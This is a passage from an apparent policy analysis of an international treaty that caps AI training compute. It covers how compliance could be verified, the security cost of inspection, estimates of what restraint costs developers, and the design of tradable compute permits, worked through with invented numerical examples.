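| Coarse power monitoring | Finding large sites and estimating totals | Deployable now |
| Workload classification | Separating training from inference | Deployable with cooperative operators, otherwise near-term |
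| Chip registry | Knowing who holds the chips | Near-term |
| Training records checked by recomputation | Confirming declared runs | Requires research and development |
| On-chip metering | Metering total use | Requires research and development |

The methods a permit market needs most are thus the least mature. Koopmanschap and Barten sound more optimistic because they instead grade methods by whether each still works as the relevant facilities get smaller. They expect officials to be able to track new chips and control monitored ones, since in the worst case officials can halt production or shut a data centre down. They are less confident about finding hidden sites. However, shutting down a data centre can enforce a ban but can't support a permit market, where developers pay to keep training and someone has to measure how much training they do.

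### What a 10 percent error does

Suppose that inspectors can measure total use to within 10 percent (an invented figure, like the rest of the example). With the budget of 60 units, developers A and B could use 66 while the meters showed 60, and the extra 6 would be enough for a run above the 5-unit limit. With the 30 percent tolerance that the European Commission gives developers for their own estimates, the error could be 18 units, enough for more than three runs at the limit.

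The error in the total depends on whether the errors at different sites cancel. If 25 equally large sites each had an independent random error of 10 percent, the typical error in the total would be 10 ÷ √25 = 2 percent, or 1.2 units. If all the sites used the same faulty type of meter, every reading could be 10 percent too low, and the total would then be off by the full 10 percent, or 6 units. Permits also give developers a financial reason to prefer meters that read low, since they don't need permits for uncounted operations.

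Mistaking one type of work for another adds further error. Suppose the two developers also perform 200 units of inference a year, which the budget doesn't cover. If inspectors mistook 3 percent of it for training, they would count 6 units too many against the budget, a tenth of the total. This error grows with the amount of inference, even if training doesn't increase.

The simplest remedy is a safety margin. If true use can exceed the metered figure by 10 percent, the regulator can issue permits for 60 ÷ 1.1, or about 54.5 units. Total training then stays within 60 units even if every meter reads low. Developers lose about 5.5 units of permits a year whether or not anyone breaks the rules. The margin also protects only the total, because an uncertainty of around 5.5 units can still conceal a run above the 5-unit limit.

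The treaty therefore needs separate monitoring for large runs. Inspectors could register every run expected to exceed half a unit and follow it from start to finish. A 10 percent error on a 5-unit run is only half a unit. If inspectors halted any run when its meter reached 4.5 units, true use would be at most 4.95, so no registered run could pass the limit unnoticed. An unregistered run of 5 units would keep 32,000 H100s busy for a year, so inspectors could look for the site instead of searching the accounts for a discrepancy.

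With both remedies, the annual total can be somewhat wrong without allowing anyone to train an enormous model. But a low limit on the size of each run would make the combination less effective. At the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, the 6 doubtful units would equal 600 full-sized runs, and each run would need far fewer chips.

### How long governments can wait

Several of these methods need years of development, and governments may lose the chance to use them. In "The Closing Window", Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain frontier AI if they came to see it as an unacceptable risk. The paper assumes a system much like the MIRI draft, with all large clusters of AI chips gathered in monitored data centres. It also assumes that governments want high assurance, and that training a model still takes far more hardware than running it. It does not assume that governments want restrictions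 today.

The paper lists 15 developments that could take the option away and sorts them by how hard they would be for governments to undo. Four are reversible, including a state's refusal to accept inspection and the political influence of AI companies. Six would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips and better methods of training across scattered sites. Five would be almost impossible to reverse, such as the discovery of more efficient algorithms or the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. The developments can also make one another worse. For example, an efficient new algorithm is a bigger problem if there are already many untracked chips to run it on.

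Barnett gives no date after which it would be too late to act. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before someone trains it, so governments might recognise that point only after passing it. Barnett recommends acting early by tracking existing chips, keeping the chip supply chain concentrated, developing monitoring methods, following the capabilities of new models and starting to exchange information with rivals.

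*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that the opportunity to require new mechanisms in chips will close between about 2032 and 2036, as more countries learn to make advanced chips and distributed training improves. If serious development of on-chip mechanisms began now, the estimates above would put them in enough chips between 2032 and 2034, which could be just in time or slightly too late.

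These dates are one author's judgement, and they are hard to dispute because nothing that happens before an invisible deadline can show that it was wrong. The case for early action is strongest for cheap measures that many kinds of agreement could use, such as a chip registry. It is weaker for governments that would settle for less certainty, and Barnett accepts that the measures would be less useful to them. But it is still a reason not to delay a per-run limit until meters are good enough for a permit market.

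### What inspection gives away

Coe and Vaynman argued in 2020, as Gan summarises them, that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre also learns how much computing power the state has and where it is, which would help a rival in a war. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls this the "transparency-security tradeoff" and notes that even basic facts about location and capacity can reveal other strategic information.

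Gan's own model measures the burden of monitoring only by the resources that states spend on it. It omits the value states place on the secrets that monitoring exposes, so it understates the burden of the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance.

Military data centres are the obvious difficulty, because a state may refuse to open them even if they contain no forbidden training, and its rival can't tell the difference. Barnett takes some encouragement from the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But access to training records could reveal methods that a rival could copy, whereas a warhead count reveals little about how to build a warhead.

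An Astral Codex Ten article treats inspection as less of a problem. It defends Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China register chips, inspect data centres and require developers to publish the size of their training runs. The article compares these rules with American controls on addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and submit to inspection. The comparison is a fair answer to people who fear a surveillance state at home, but it doesn't answer Coe and Vaynman, because pharmacies don't have to admit inspectors from a rival power.

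Technology can reduce how much sensitive information verification exposes. Confidential computing, a security feature of recent chips, lets both sides run agreed test code on a private model and see only the result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that this would be secure against every state. It also suggests that the parties jointly build and guard neutral data centres for sensitive checks such as reruns. External power sensors never read the data, so they seem to reveal less. But Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and even the weights of models, so a state would want to know what a sensor records and who receives it.

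Flexible terms generally require more disclosure. Under a per-run ban, a state has to show that it has carried out no forbidden run. Under a permit system, it also has to show how much compute it uses for training throughout the year, and its permit purchases may reveal when it is preparing a large run. In the first invented example, states A and B together saved $3 billion a year when B bought one unit from A. If the extra metering exposed secrets they valued at more than that, they would be better off without the trade.

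## Estimating what restraint costs developers

Flexible terms justify the extra inspection only if they save enough, which depends on what developers lose by training less. The most useful figure here is the *marginal cost* of restraint, the loss from the last unit of compute a developer gives up. It normally rises as the cut gets deeper, because a developer drops its least useful training first. The *slope* measures how fast it rises.

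If two developers cut compute equally, trading permits saves money only if the marginal cost of cutting has risen faster for one than for the other. How fast marginal cost rises also determines how many extra permits a price ceiling requires. If it rises by $100 million with every unit of compute cut, selling one extra permit lowers it by $100 million. If it rises by only $1 million per unit, the regulator has to sell 100 permits to lower it by the same amount.

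Analysts can estimate such costs fairly well for a power plant in a carbon market, but training compute differs from power generation in five ways that make estimation harder. A plant's owner knows the prices of coal and gas, saves money on fuel it doesn't burn, can cut back one tonne at a time, sells the same electricity whatever its competitors do, and can't expect research to triple its efficiency within a year.

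### What developers spend

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference. Epoch calls these figures somewhat speculative because they come from press reports. Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing provides firmer figures. Compute cost the company $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Of that, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers, at most $640 million to serving free users, and at least $5.93 billion to training, research and internal use. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, and that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold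 at OpenAI.

Only a minority of spending on research compute goes to the final training runs that produce released models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that share for OpenAI and for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, that had disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final runs. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released.

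The table combines these figures with Epoch AI's estimate of how OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 and with an estimate for 2024 given in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). The last column covers slightly different months from the others.

| Developer and period | Research compute | Share of all compute spending | Final runs as a share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
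| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | about 75% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | no figure | about 50% | no figure |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | about 60% | no figure |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93 billion, with internal use | at least 66% | no figure |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | 79% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | 95% | 12.3% |

A per-run limit therefore applies directly to only a small part of what developers spend, while a total budget that counts experiments covers most of it. (Denain and Wu note that experiments leave chips idle more often, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of dollars.) But the loss from a per-run limit can be much larger than the cost of the forbidden run. OpenAI spent $500 million on final runs that turned billions of dollars of research into products, and some of that research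 would have been worth much less if OpenAI couldn't have used it at full scale.

### The rental price of one unit

The running example counts compute in units of 10^26 FLOP. Denain and Wu convert FLOP into dollars with a formula that also works here:

cost = FLOP ÷ (useful FLOP per second per chip × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a 16-bit format. If training achieves 40 percent of that speed, each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and one unit of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the unit costs about $139 million.

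For a Chinese-market version of the H100 with the same top speed, Denain and Wu assume that ordinary training uses 15 to 35 percent of the chip's speed and that an hour costs $1.50 to $3.00. These ranges put the cost of a unit between $120 million and $560 million. Reinforcement learning is less efficient because the model spends much of its time generating attempts. If reinforcement learning used 10 percent of the chip's speed, a unit would cost four times the first estimate.

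Newer chips don't necessarily make a unit of compute cheaper, because they also rent for more. Nvidia rates its B200 at about 2.3 times the speed of an H100 in the same number format, so at equal utilisation it lowers the cost of a unit only if it rents for less than about $4.50 an hour. Market prices are only a rough guide. Transformer reports that the performance of rented Nvidia chips can vary by as much as 38 percent, and that the largest AI companies negotiate their prices in secret.

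At an annual rent of $139 million per unit, developer A's 60 units would cost $8.3 billion a year and developer B's 40 would cost $5.6 billion. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on research and internal use in six months, so these hypothetical developers are not unrealistically large.

### Chips that are already paid for

Giving up a unit would save A the rent if it could return its chips, but usually it can't. Of the deals that Tom's Hardware lists for Anthropic, those with Google and Amazon require minimum payments whether or not Anthropic uses the chips. The main exception is a deal with SpaceXAI, which Anthropic can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, and would owe about 80 percent of this even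 if it cancelled or used less. A developer that owns its data centre would also save very little by switching it off. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build but only $0.9 billion a year to run.

But the chips can be used for other work, so the loss from giving up a unit of training is its value in training minus its value in the best permitted use, which is usually inference. Demand seems plentiful. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough compute to serve everyone, and Anthropic's filing also describes demand above capacity. The filing calls the company's compute "a single, fungible pool", but it also warns, as Gan notes, that leased equipment may prove poorly suited to the company's needs. That could happen to a cluster built for training once the training stops.

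Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of what inference could earn. In the first half of 2026, it took in $16.29 billion from paying customers and spent $2.38 billion on compute to serve them, earning about $6.80 in revenue for each dollar of compute. At that rate, a $139 million unit would bring in about $950 million.

That is far too optimistic for a large shift, because developers would have to lower prices to sell all the extra capacity. Gan cites estimates that the short-run price elasticity of demand for AI text is just above one, which means that a 1 percent price cut raises usage by slightly more than 1 percent and hardly changes total revenue. One developer could win customers from its rivals, or sell to people it had been turning away. But if a treaty freed chips at every developer at once, the industry might earn little extra from them at first. Customers may respond more strongly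 over several years, once they have built products around cheaper AI.

The cost also changes as contracts end. Anthropic links its current revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier. If a treaty gave developers two years' notice, they could order fewer chips and save part of the rent. Chip makers and data-centre owners would then bear more of the loss. Some of those owners have borrowed against future rents, so their lenders might lose money too. A government estimating the national cost would have to include the losses of all these firms.

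### The cost curves in the example

Before the treaty, a developer that can move its chips freely between training and inference will do so until the last unit of compute is worth as much in one use as in the other. Moving the first unit out of training to meet the cap therefore costs almost nothing. Each further unit costs more, because the developer has to cancel increasingly valuable training and sell the added inference to customers who pay less and less.

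In the invented example, suppose that A's last unit is worth $400 million in either training or inference. Each unit that A moves to inference raises the value of the next unit of training by $18 million and lowers the value of the next unit of inference by $12 million, so A's marginal cost is $30 million times the number of units it gives up. After A has moved 20 units, the next unit is worth $760 million in training and $160 million in inference, a difference of $600 million. The total cost of giving up 20 units is the area under the marginal cost line, ½ × 20 × $600 million = $6 billion. If the freed chips had to stand idle, the total would be $11.6 billion.

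B's marginal cost is only $10 million times the number of units it gives up, perhaps because it has a longer queue of customers. If it gives up the same 20 units, its marginal cost is $200 million and its total cost is $2 billion.

To combine the two curves, take any marginal cost p, in millions of dollars, and ask how much each developer would give up before reaching it. A gives up p/30 units and B gives up p/10, so together they give up

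p/30 + p/10 = 4p/30 = p/7.5.

The combined marginal cost is therefore $7.5 million times the total number of units given up. It rises more slowly than either developer's own curve because the two share the cut. The treaty reduces training from 100 units to 60. If the developers divide the 40-unit cut as cheaply as possible, A gives up 10 units, B gives up 30, and the last unit costs each of them $300 million. (A permit market is one way to reach that division.)

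These curves describe a single year. If demand without a treaty doubled to 200 units while the budget stayed at 60, developers would have to give up 140 units, and on the same line, giving up the last one would cost $1.05 billion. With compute spending growing three- or fourfold a year, a cap that looks affordable at signing can become very expensive even if its terms don't change.

### When a run can't shrink

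The smooth curves assume that a developer can give up any amount of training. But suppose customers will buy A's model only if it matches the best one available, which takes a full 5-unit run. A 4-unit run is then worthless to A. Giving up the first unit costs A the value of the whole run, $375 million on the figures above, and giving up the other four costs nothing more. A would sell its permits in blocks of five, and a buyer that needed only four might find no seller.

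If B's runs are equally rigid, the combined curve rises in steps. At any price between $275 million and $325 million per unit, A gives up two runs and B gives up six, a total of 40 units, so the price could settle anywhere in that range instead of at $300 million. If the treaty required a cut of 38 units, no price would produce exactly that cut, because the developers would give up 35 units at a price just below $275 million and 40 at a price just above it.

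Real developers are probably more flexible than this. They can plan a smaller run in advance, and a model trained with 4 units is usually only somewhat worse than one trained with 5. Denain and Wu's figures also suggest that most research spending goes to things other than final runs, and developers can trim experiments in small amounts. The problem is most serious for a small developer whose permits cover only one competitive run, or for any developer that runs out of permits halfway through a run.

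### Restraint alone and restraint by everyone

An AI model loses much of its commercial value when a rival releases a better one. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest reported quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 145 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 45 percent in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes part of the slowdown to a period when its models were weaker relative to those of OpenAI and others, although there are other explanations, including seasonal variation.

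This makes restraint much more expensive for a developer acting alone. By August, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $105 billion, according to Epoch AI (2026). If 5 percent of that moved from one to the other, the first would lose more than $5 billion a year. In the example, A might lose $6 billion by cutting 20 units alongside B, and another $5 billion from departing customers if it cut them alone. The curves above therefore apply only if the treaty also binds B. Mowshowitz similarly interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will invite outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

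Joint restraint could even be profitable at first. If each model stayed competitive for a year instead of six months, a developer could earn more from it before paying for the next one. Developers currently have to spend heavily just to keep their positions, and a treaty would let them all spend less without changing their ranking.

However, this depends on what happens to the developers behind the leaders. TechCentral.ie cites an Epoch estimate that models anyone can download trail the leading commercial models by only about four months. Under a fixed per-run limit, the leaders would have to stop at the limit while followers could lawfully catch up to it. The leaders would then lose their advantage and, with it, much of their ability to charge high prices. Joint restraint therefore costs a leader less than unilateral restraint, but it still costs a leader more than a follower, and more still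 if some followers operate from countries outside the agreement.

Rivalry also increases what a developer loses by selling a permit. If B buys A's permit and uses it to train a better model, A loses some of its customers as well as the training the permit would have allowed.

### Replacing compute with research

Developers can also respond to a cap by finding better training methods. If A's researchers improved efficiency by a quarter, 48 units would do the work of 60, which would replace 12 of the 20 units A gave up under an equal cut. This would require staff and experiments, and the experiments might use up permits.

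Gan models the speed of AI research as proportional to compute raised to a power, ε. If ε is 1, a 40 percent cut in research compute slows research by 40 percent. If ε is 0.5, the same cut leaves research at 77 percent of its former speed, and if it is 0.3, at 86 percent. Gan assumes a baseline of 0.5 rather than estimating it. Nobody has measured ε well, although it affects the slope of the cost curve more than any other number.

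In Gan's model, the delay also depends on whether compute keeps growing. Gan starts with an 18-month research programme in which compute doubles every six months. Halving the share of compute that goes to research delays completion by only 4.1 months, because the developer keeps getting more chips. A treaty with a fixed compute budget would stop that growth. Under Gan's equations, freezing research compute at its starting level, with no initial cut, would delay the same programme by about 14 months. Adding a 40 percent cut would raise the delay to about 23 months.

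Better training methods can raise or lower the cost of restraint. If customers want a particular capability, such as reliable translation, a developer that can provide it with less compute loses less under a cap. If customers will always pay more for the best model, better methods make each unit of compute more productive and therefore more costly to give up. If a treaty also restricted research into training methods, as the MIRI draft would, developers could not substitute better methods for compute, but the productivity of compute would also rise more slowly.

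Gan's model is one reason to doubt the example's curves. Taking one percent of a developer's total compute away from research delays completion by 0.11 months if research has half the compute, but by 0.09 months if it has 65 percent, because the same loss is a smaller share of the research compute. By that logic, A, the larger developer, should have the flatter curve. The example gives A the steeper curve, which makes sense if A is the leader and has more customers to lose.

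### Reasons to exaggerate

Negotiators would have to get most of these figures from the developers, who benefit from exaggerating them. A developer that claims high costs can ask for more free permits, a lower price ceiling or easier exceptions.

Suppose B tells the negotiators that its marginal cost is $30 million times the units it gives up, when the true figure is $10 million. B then appears identical to A, so the negotiators ask each developer for 20 units instead of asking A for 10 and B for 30. If the two don't trade afterwards, B's true cost falls from $4.5 billion to $2 billion, while A's rises from $1.5 billion to $6 billion. The lie saves B $2.5 billion and raises the combined cost by $2 billion. It also leads the negotiators to expect a marginal cost of $600 million at the cap, twice the lowest achievable figure, so they could set a price ceiling at the wrong level.

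Outsiders would find it hard to catch a developer that overstated the cost of restraint. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its compute between training, research and customers, and its public filing omits the total of its commitments. Market prices can also mislead. A former trader told the publication Transformer that a cloud company could report a high price for its chips to support its borrowing, while quietly discounting storage in the same contract. A developer could cite that price as evidence of what its training was worth.

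Governments have their own reasons to exaggerate their losses from a treaty. A state that appears to lose heavily can demand a larger allocation or concessions on other matters, and it can add military and strategic losses that don't appear in any company's accounts. It may also repeat its developers' claims because it has no better information.

Some evidence is harder to manipulate. Companies face legal penalties for misleading investors, so statements in a share prospectus deserve more weight than claims in a lobbying campaign. If a company tells investors that its chips can easily switch to serving customers, it would struggle to convince negotiators that the chips would be useless without training. Regulators could also collect developers' training plans before a treaty is under discussion. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, would require developers to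 submit a training timeline and estimates of capability progress before each large run. Those documents would record what developers expected from training before they had a reason to inflate its value.

A state that exaggerates the cost of restraint also takes a risk. If it claims that restraint would cost it $12 billion a year, it implies to its rivals that it could gain that much by cheating, and they may demand more intrusive inspections in response.

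## Allocating and trading compute permits

In the running example, the treaty allows 60 units of training a year, and developers A and B would use 100 without it. Drafters have to decide who holds the permits, how to share them out at the start, whether holders may sell them abroad, and whether unused permits carry over to later years.

### States or firms as holders

Older agreements have let either states or companies hold tradable permits. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, states held emission rights and could sell them to one another. In the European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005, power companies and factories hold the permits.

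Firms usually find savings faster than governments because they know their own costs, whereas a government has to ask developers, who benefit from exaggerating those costs. But a developer deciding whether to sell permits to a foreign rival would weigh the price against its own lost profit and ignore any military disadvantage to its country. A treaty between rival states could therefore give the permits to the states, which would distribute them to their developers and keep the right to refuse sales abroad.

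The treaty also needs a rule for whose permits cover training abroad. Counting each run against the host country's permits would be simplest, because inspectors count chips where they are located, but it would let country A rent a data centre in country B and train there on B's permits. B's total would be the same as if B had trained the model itself, but A would own the model. Counting the run against the permits of the country whose government or companies control the finished weights would close this gap, although inspectors would then have to trace ownership through subsidiaries and joint ventures.

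### The first division

The easiest rule to negotiate is probably *grandfathering*, which shares permits out by past use. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, write it as

permits = γ × past use,

where γ is a fraction below one. With γ at 0.6, A receives 36 units and B receives 24. The leader keeps its lead, which makes the rule easier for the leader to accept and harder for anyone trying to catch up. It also rewards developers for training more before the base year. If A raised its use to 80 units during the negotiations and the parties divided the same 60 permits by the new figures, A's share would rise to 40. An earlier base year would prevent this, but in an industry that grows several-fold a year, old figures soon look unfair to newcomers.

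Equal shares would give each developer 30 units. Rival states might like this symmetry, as START also set equal limits on warheads. Without trading, however, A would have to give up half its training and B only a quarter, and their combined cost of restraint would be $14 billion a year, compared with $9.92 billion under grandfathering.

Bornstein and Bedi prefer *benchmarking*, which they describe as the most common way to give permits away in existing carbon markets. A steel company's permits are calculated by multiplying its steel output by an efficient producer's emissions per tonne and by an adjustment factor. Efficient companies therefore have permits to spare. Training has no obvious equivalent of a tonne of steel. A regulator could measure output by capability, but it would then give the most permits to developers who get the most capability from each FLOP, and that kind of progress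 weakens the cap.

An *auction* doesn't require records of past compute use, and it gives developers a reason to be honest about what restraint would cost them. A developer that claims an enormous cost has to bid accordingly or expose its claim as false. Auctions also raise a lot of money, so governments would argue about who gets it.

The European carbon market shows what can happen when regulators give permits away on poor data. Companies received almost all the early permits free, under plans that national governments drew up. In 2006 the first verified figures revealed that companies had more permits than they needed. The price fell by about half within weeks and was close to zero by the end of 2007. As Christoph points out in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, regulators later tightened the cap, and covered emissions have since fallen by roughly 47 percent.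 (Subsidies for renewable power and a recession helped too.)

A compute treaty has less room to recover from issuing too many permits. If A and B overstated their past use by a fifth and the treaty set the budget at 60 percent of what they claimed, it would issue 72 permits instead of 60. The 12 extra permits would cover two full-sized runs a year, and tightening the budget later would not delete the resulting models.

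### What trade saves

Suppose the treaty grandfathers the permits and lets A and B trade. Before any trade, A gives up 24 units at a marginal cost of $720 million, and B gives up 16 units at a marginal cost of $160 million. Both would gain if A bought a permit from B for $400 million. As they trade, A's marginal cost falls and B's rises until both reach $300 million, at which point A has bought 14 units.

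| Invented figures, per year | A without trade | A with trade | B without trade | B with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units used | 36 | 50 | 24 | 10 |
| Cost of restraint | $8.64 billion | $1.50 billion | $1.28 billion | $4.50 billion |
| Paid for permits | 0 | $4.20 billion | 0 | −$4.20 billion |
| Net cost | $8.64 billion | $5.70 billion | $1.28 billion | $0.30 billion |

The combined cost falls from $9.92 billion to $6 billion, both sides are better off, and total training stays at 60 units.

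If trade is free and competitive, how permits are first divided doesn't affect who ends up training. With equal shares, A would buy 20 units instead of 14 and still finish with 50, but its net cost would be $7.5 billion and B would make a profit of $1.5 billion. In an auction, A and B would pay $18 billion for the 60 permits. If the treaty returned that money in equal parts, each would end up in the same financial position as with equal shares. If the parties care only about money, negotiators can therefore treat the division as a purely financial question.

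### Why a rival might refuse

A uses five times as much training compute as B with trade, compared with 1.5 times without it, which was also the ratio before the treaty. The per-run limit still prevents A from training a larger model than B can, but A can now do ten full-sized runs a year and B only two. A therefore gets more attempts at a breakthrough and can run more of the experiments that improve later models.

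B's government may care more about A's lead than about its own developer's profits. The trade gains B $0.98 billion but widens A's lead from 12 units to 40. If each of those 28 extra units costs B more than $35 million in the government's view, it should refuse to let its developer sell at $300 million.

A could offer more, up to $510 million for each of the 14 extra units, because together they save it $7.14 billion. At that price B would gain $3.92 billion, enough to make up for A's wider lead as long as B puts the cost of each unit of added lead at less than $140 million. If B put that cost higher, the two could still agree on a smaller trade, but at $280 million or more they could not profitably trade even a fraction of a unit.

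These limits assume that A places no value on its lead. If A valued each unit of its lead as much as B feared it, A would be willing to pay exactly the extra amount that B demanded, so rivalry would raise the price without reducing the trade. Governments are unlikely to see it this way, because a state that fears for its independence may not believe that any sum would compensate it, especially if the buyer could later use its advantage to take the money back.

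### Limiting who may buy

The simplest remedy is to ban sales between rival states and let developers trade only at home. Suppose A's country has two developers instead of one, with the same combined cost curve. One developer's marginal cost rises by $40 million with each unit it gives up, and the other's by $120 million. If each has to give up 12 of the 24 units the country must cut, together they lose $11.52 billion. If they can trade, the first gives up 18 and the second 6, and the loss falls to $8.64 billion. Domestic trade saves $2.88 billion without changing the balance between the two countries, but it doesn't help a country with only one developer.

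A limit on permit holdings would allow some trade across borders. The first few permits traded save the most, because the two developers' marginal costs are furthest apart at the start, so even a tight limit preserves a good part of the gain from trade.

| Rule (invented figures) | A's units | B's units | Ratio | Combined cost | Share of the possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade across borders | 36 | 24 | 1.5 | $9.92 billion | 0 |
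| A may hold at most 40 | 40 | 20 | 2 | $8.00 billion | 49% |
| A may hold at most 45 | 45 | 15 | 3 | $6.50 billion | 87% |
| No limit | 50 | 10 | 5 | $6.00 billion | 100% |

A limit of 45 looks attractive in this example, but it works only if it is clear who really controls each permit. A could finance a friendly company in B's country, let it train the model and then license the weights from it. The treaty would have to count affiliated companies together and treat the transfer of a finished model as a permit sale.

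The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, suggests another arrangement. It let a party transfer part of its production allowance to another party, as long as their combined production stayed within their combined limits and they notified the treaty's secretariat. Transfers were meant to let companies close inefficient plants and concentrate production elsewhere. The protocol also limited each country's consumption, which it defined as production plus imports minus exports. A transfer therefore allowed the receiving country to produce more of the chemicals but not to consume more.

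A compute treaty could make the same distinction. A developer in B might train on A's chips because electricity is cheaper there, while B kept the permits and the model. The two sides would save on data centres, and the balance of training would stay the same. But B would have to trust A's operators with its weights, so the arrangement suits allies better than rivals. Allies could also pool their permits, as European Union members pooled their Kyoto targets, without raising either rival bloc's total.

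The Clean Air Act, which implemented the Montreal Protocol in the United States, required trades in production allowances to leave total production lower than it would otherwise have been. A compute treaty could do the same by cancelling a tenth of the permits in each sale, so that a buyer of 14 units could use only 12.6. Each trade would then make everyone else slightly safer, although it wouldn't help a rival concerned mainly about the gap between its compute and the buyer's.

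### Few buyers and sellers

The $300 million price is based on the assumption that neither side can influence it. But the example has one buyer and one seller, and a real market might have only a handful of each.

Suppose B can set the price. To sell x units, it can charge at most $720 million minus $30 million times x for each, because A values each further permit less. B earns the most by selling only 8 units at $480 million each. It then makes a profit of $0.96 billion instead of bearing a net cost of $0.30 billion, and the combined cost of restraint rises from $6 billion to $6.72 billion. If A could set the price instead, it would buy 11.2 units at $272 million each. In both cases, the side that sets the price gets a better one by trading less than it would in a competitive market.

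In this example, market power costs surprisingly little and even reduces the security problem. When B holds back permits, A uses 44 units and B uses 16, a ratio of 2.75 instead of 5. A government that wants a narrower gap might be quite happy for its developer to act as a monopolist. (A ceiling on the permit price would limit how far it could go.)

The economist Robert Hahn showed in 1984 that a dominant trader distorts the market least if its initial allocation equals what it would hold after competitive trading. A would therefore start with 50 permits and B with 10. B would be unlikely to accept this unless A compensated it some other way, so the remedy is open to the same objection as the trade itself.

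A more serious danger is that a state could buy permits to keep them from its rival. An environmental group that buys and cancels carbon permits benefits everyone else, but if A bought all 24 of B's permits and left them unused, B's developer would have to stop training, even though total training would fall. That would cost B's developer $280 million per permit, or $6.72 billion in total. Anthropic spent nearly $6.72 billion on research and internal compute in the first half of 2026, so a large developer with government backing could afford the purchase. Kyoto's reserve rule would help here. It required each selling state to keep a minimum holding, normally the lower of 90 percent of its allocation and a figure based on its recent emissions. In the example, a minimum holding of 15 units for B would have the same effect as a maximum of 45 for A.

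### Saving permits for later

Carbon markets usually let companies save unused permits. Emitting a tonne next year instead of this year makes almost no difference to the climate, and saving permits keeps prices steadier. Early European permits expired at the end of 2007, which is partly why their price fell to nearly zero. Bornstein and Bedi would also allow saving in their system.

Saved training permits are more dangerous because a FLOP becomes more productive with time. Suppose the treaty cuts the annual budget by two-thirds each year to match a threefold gain in efficiency. The budget falls from 60 units to 20 in the second year, and A's share falls from 36 to 12. If A saves 12 permits from the first year, it can use 24 in the second, more than the entire budget for that year, so the annual cap would no longer restrain a party willing to wait. Each saved unit also achieves as much as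 3 units would have in the first year.

The treaty could shrink saved permits at the same rate as the budget, so that 12 would become 4. Or it could let permits expire each December, with an allowance for runs that straddle the new year. Expiry gives developers a reason to rush through low-value training at the end of the year, but those runs would still have to stay within the per-run limit. A cap on chips also helps, since nobody can use a large store of permits quickly without enough hardware.

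Letting states borrow from next year's permits would be worse than letting them save unused ones, because a state could use the borrowed permits and then leave the treaty before returning them.

### When states choose their own allocations

In the schemes described so far, the parties fix the total before they trade. But states sometimes set their own limits, as European governments partly did in the first years of the carbon market. In *International Emissions Trading with Endogenous Allowance Choices*, the economist Carsten Helm (2003) showed that the prospect of trade affects the limits states choose. States that worry little about pollution may issue more permits because they can sell them, while states that worry a great deal tend to issue fewer, so trade can raise or lower the total.

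The cost curves in the example illustrate this. Suppose no treaty fixes the shares, and that avoiding one unit of training anywhere is worth $210 million to A's government and $330 million to B's. If they can't trade, each cuts training until the marginal cost of cutting equals that value. A gives up 7 units and B gives up 33, leaving a total of 60.

If the parties can trade permits, the price settles at $270 million. A then has a reason to issue permits that it values at only $210 million, and it stops only when issuing more would lower the price of all the permits it sells.

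| Permits each state issues (invented figures) | A | B | Total training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without trade | 53 | 7 | 60 |
| With trade | 59 | 5 | 64 |

A sells 8 permits to B and gains $0.84 billion. B loses $1.68 billion, counting the harm it attributes to the extra training, so it would have preferred no market. If the values were $390 million for A and $270 million for B, trade would instead reduce the total from 60 to 56.

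Helm's model covers states that set their limits without cooperating, so it doesn't count against trade under a jointly agreed budget. But if each state could revise its allocation every year, the less worried one would have a reason to ask for more, because it could sell the extra permits. A treaty should therefore fix national shares before trading begins and make them hard to increase.

### Permits as payment for joining

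Because permits are worth money, negotiators can use them to compensate a state that would otherwise stay out. Suppose A's government values the safety the treaty provides at $5 billion a year and B's at $2 billion. With grandfathered shares and free trade, the treaty costs A $5.7 billion, so A refuses to join. If the negotiators move 3 permits from B to A, worth $0.9 billion, the treaty costs A $4.8 billion and B $1.2 billion, so both gain by joining.

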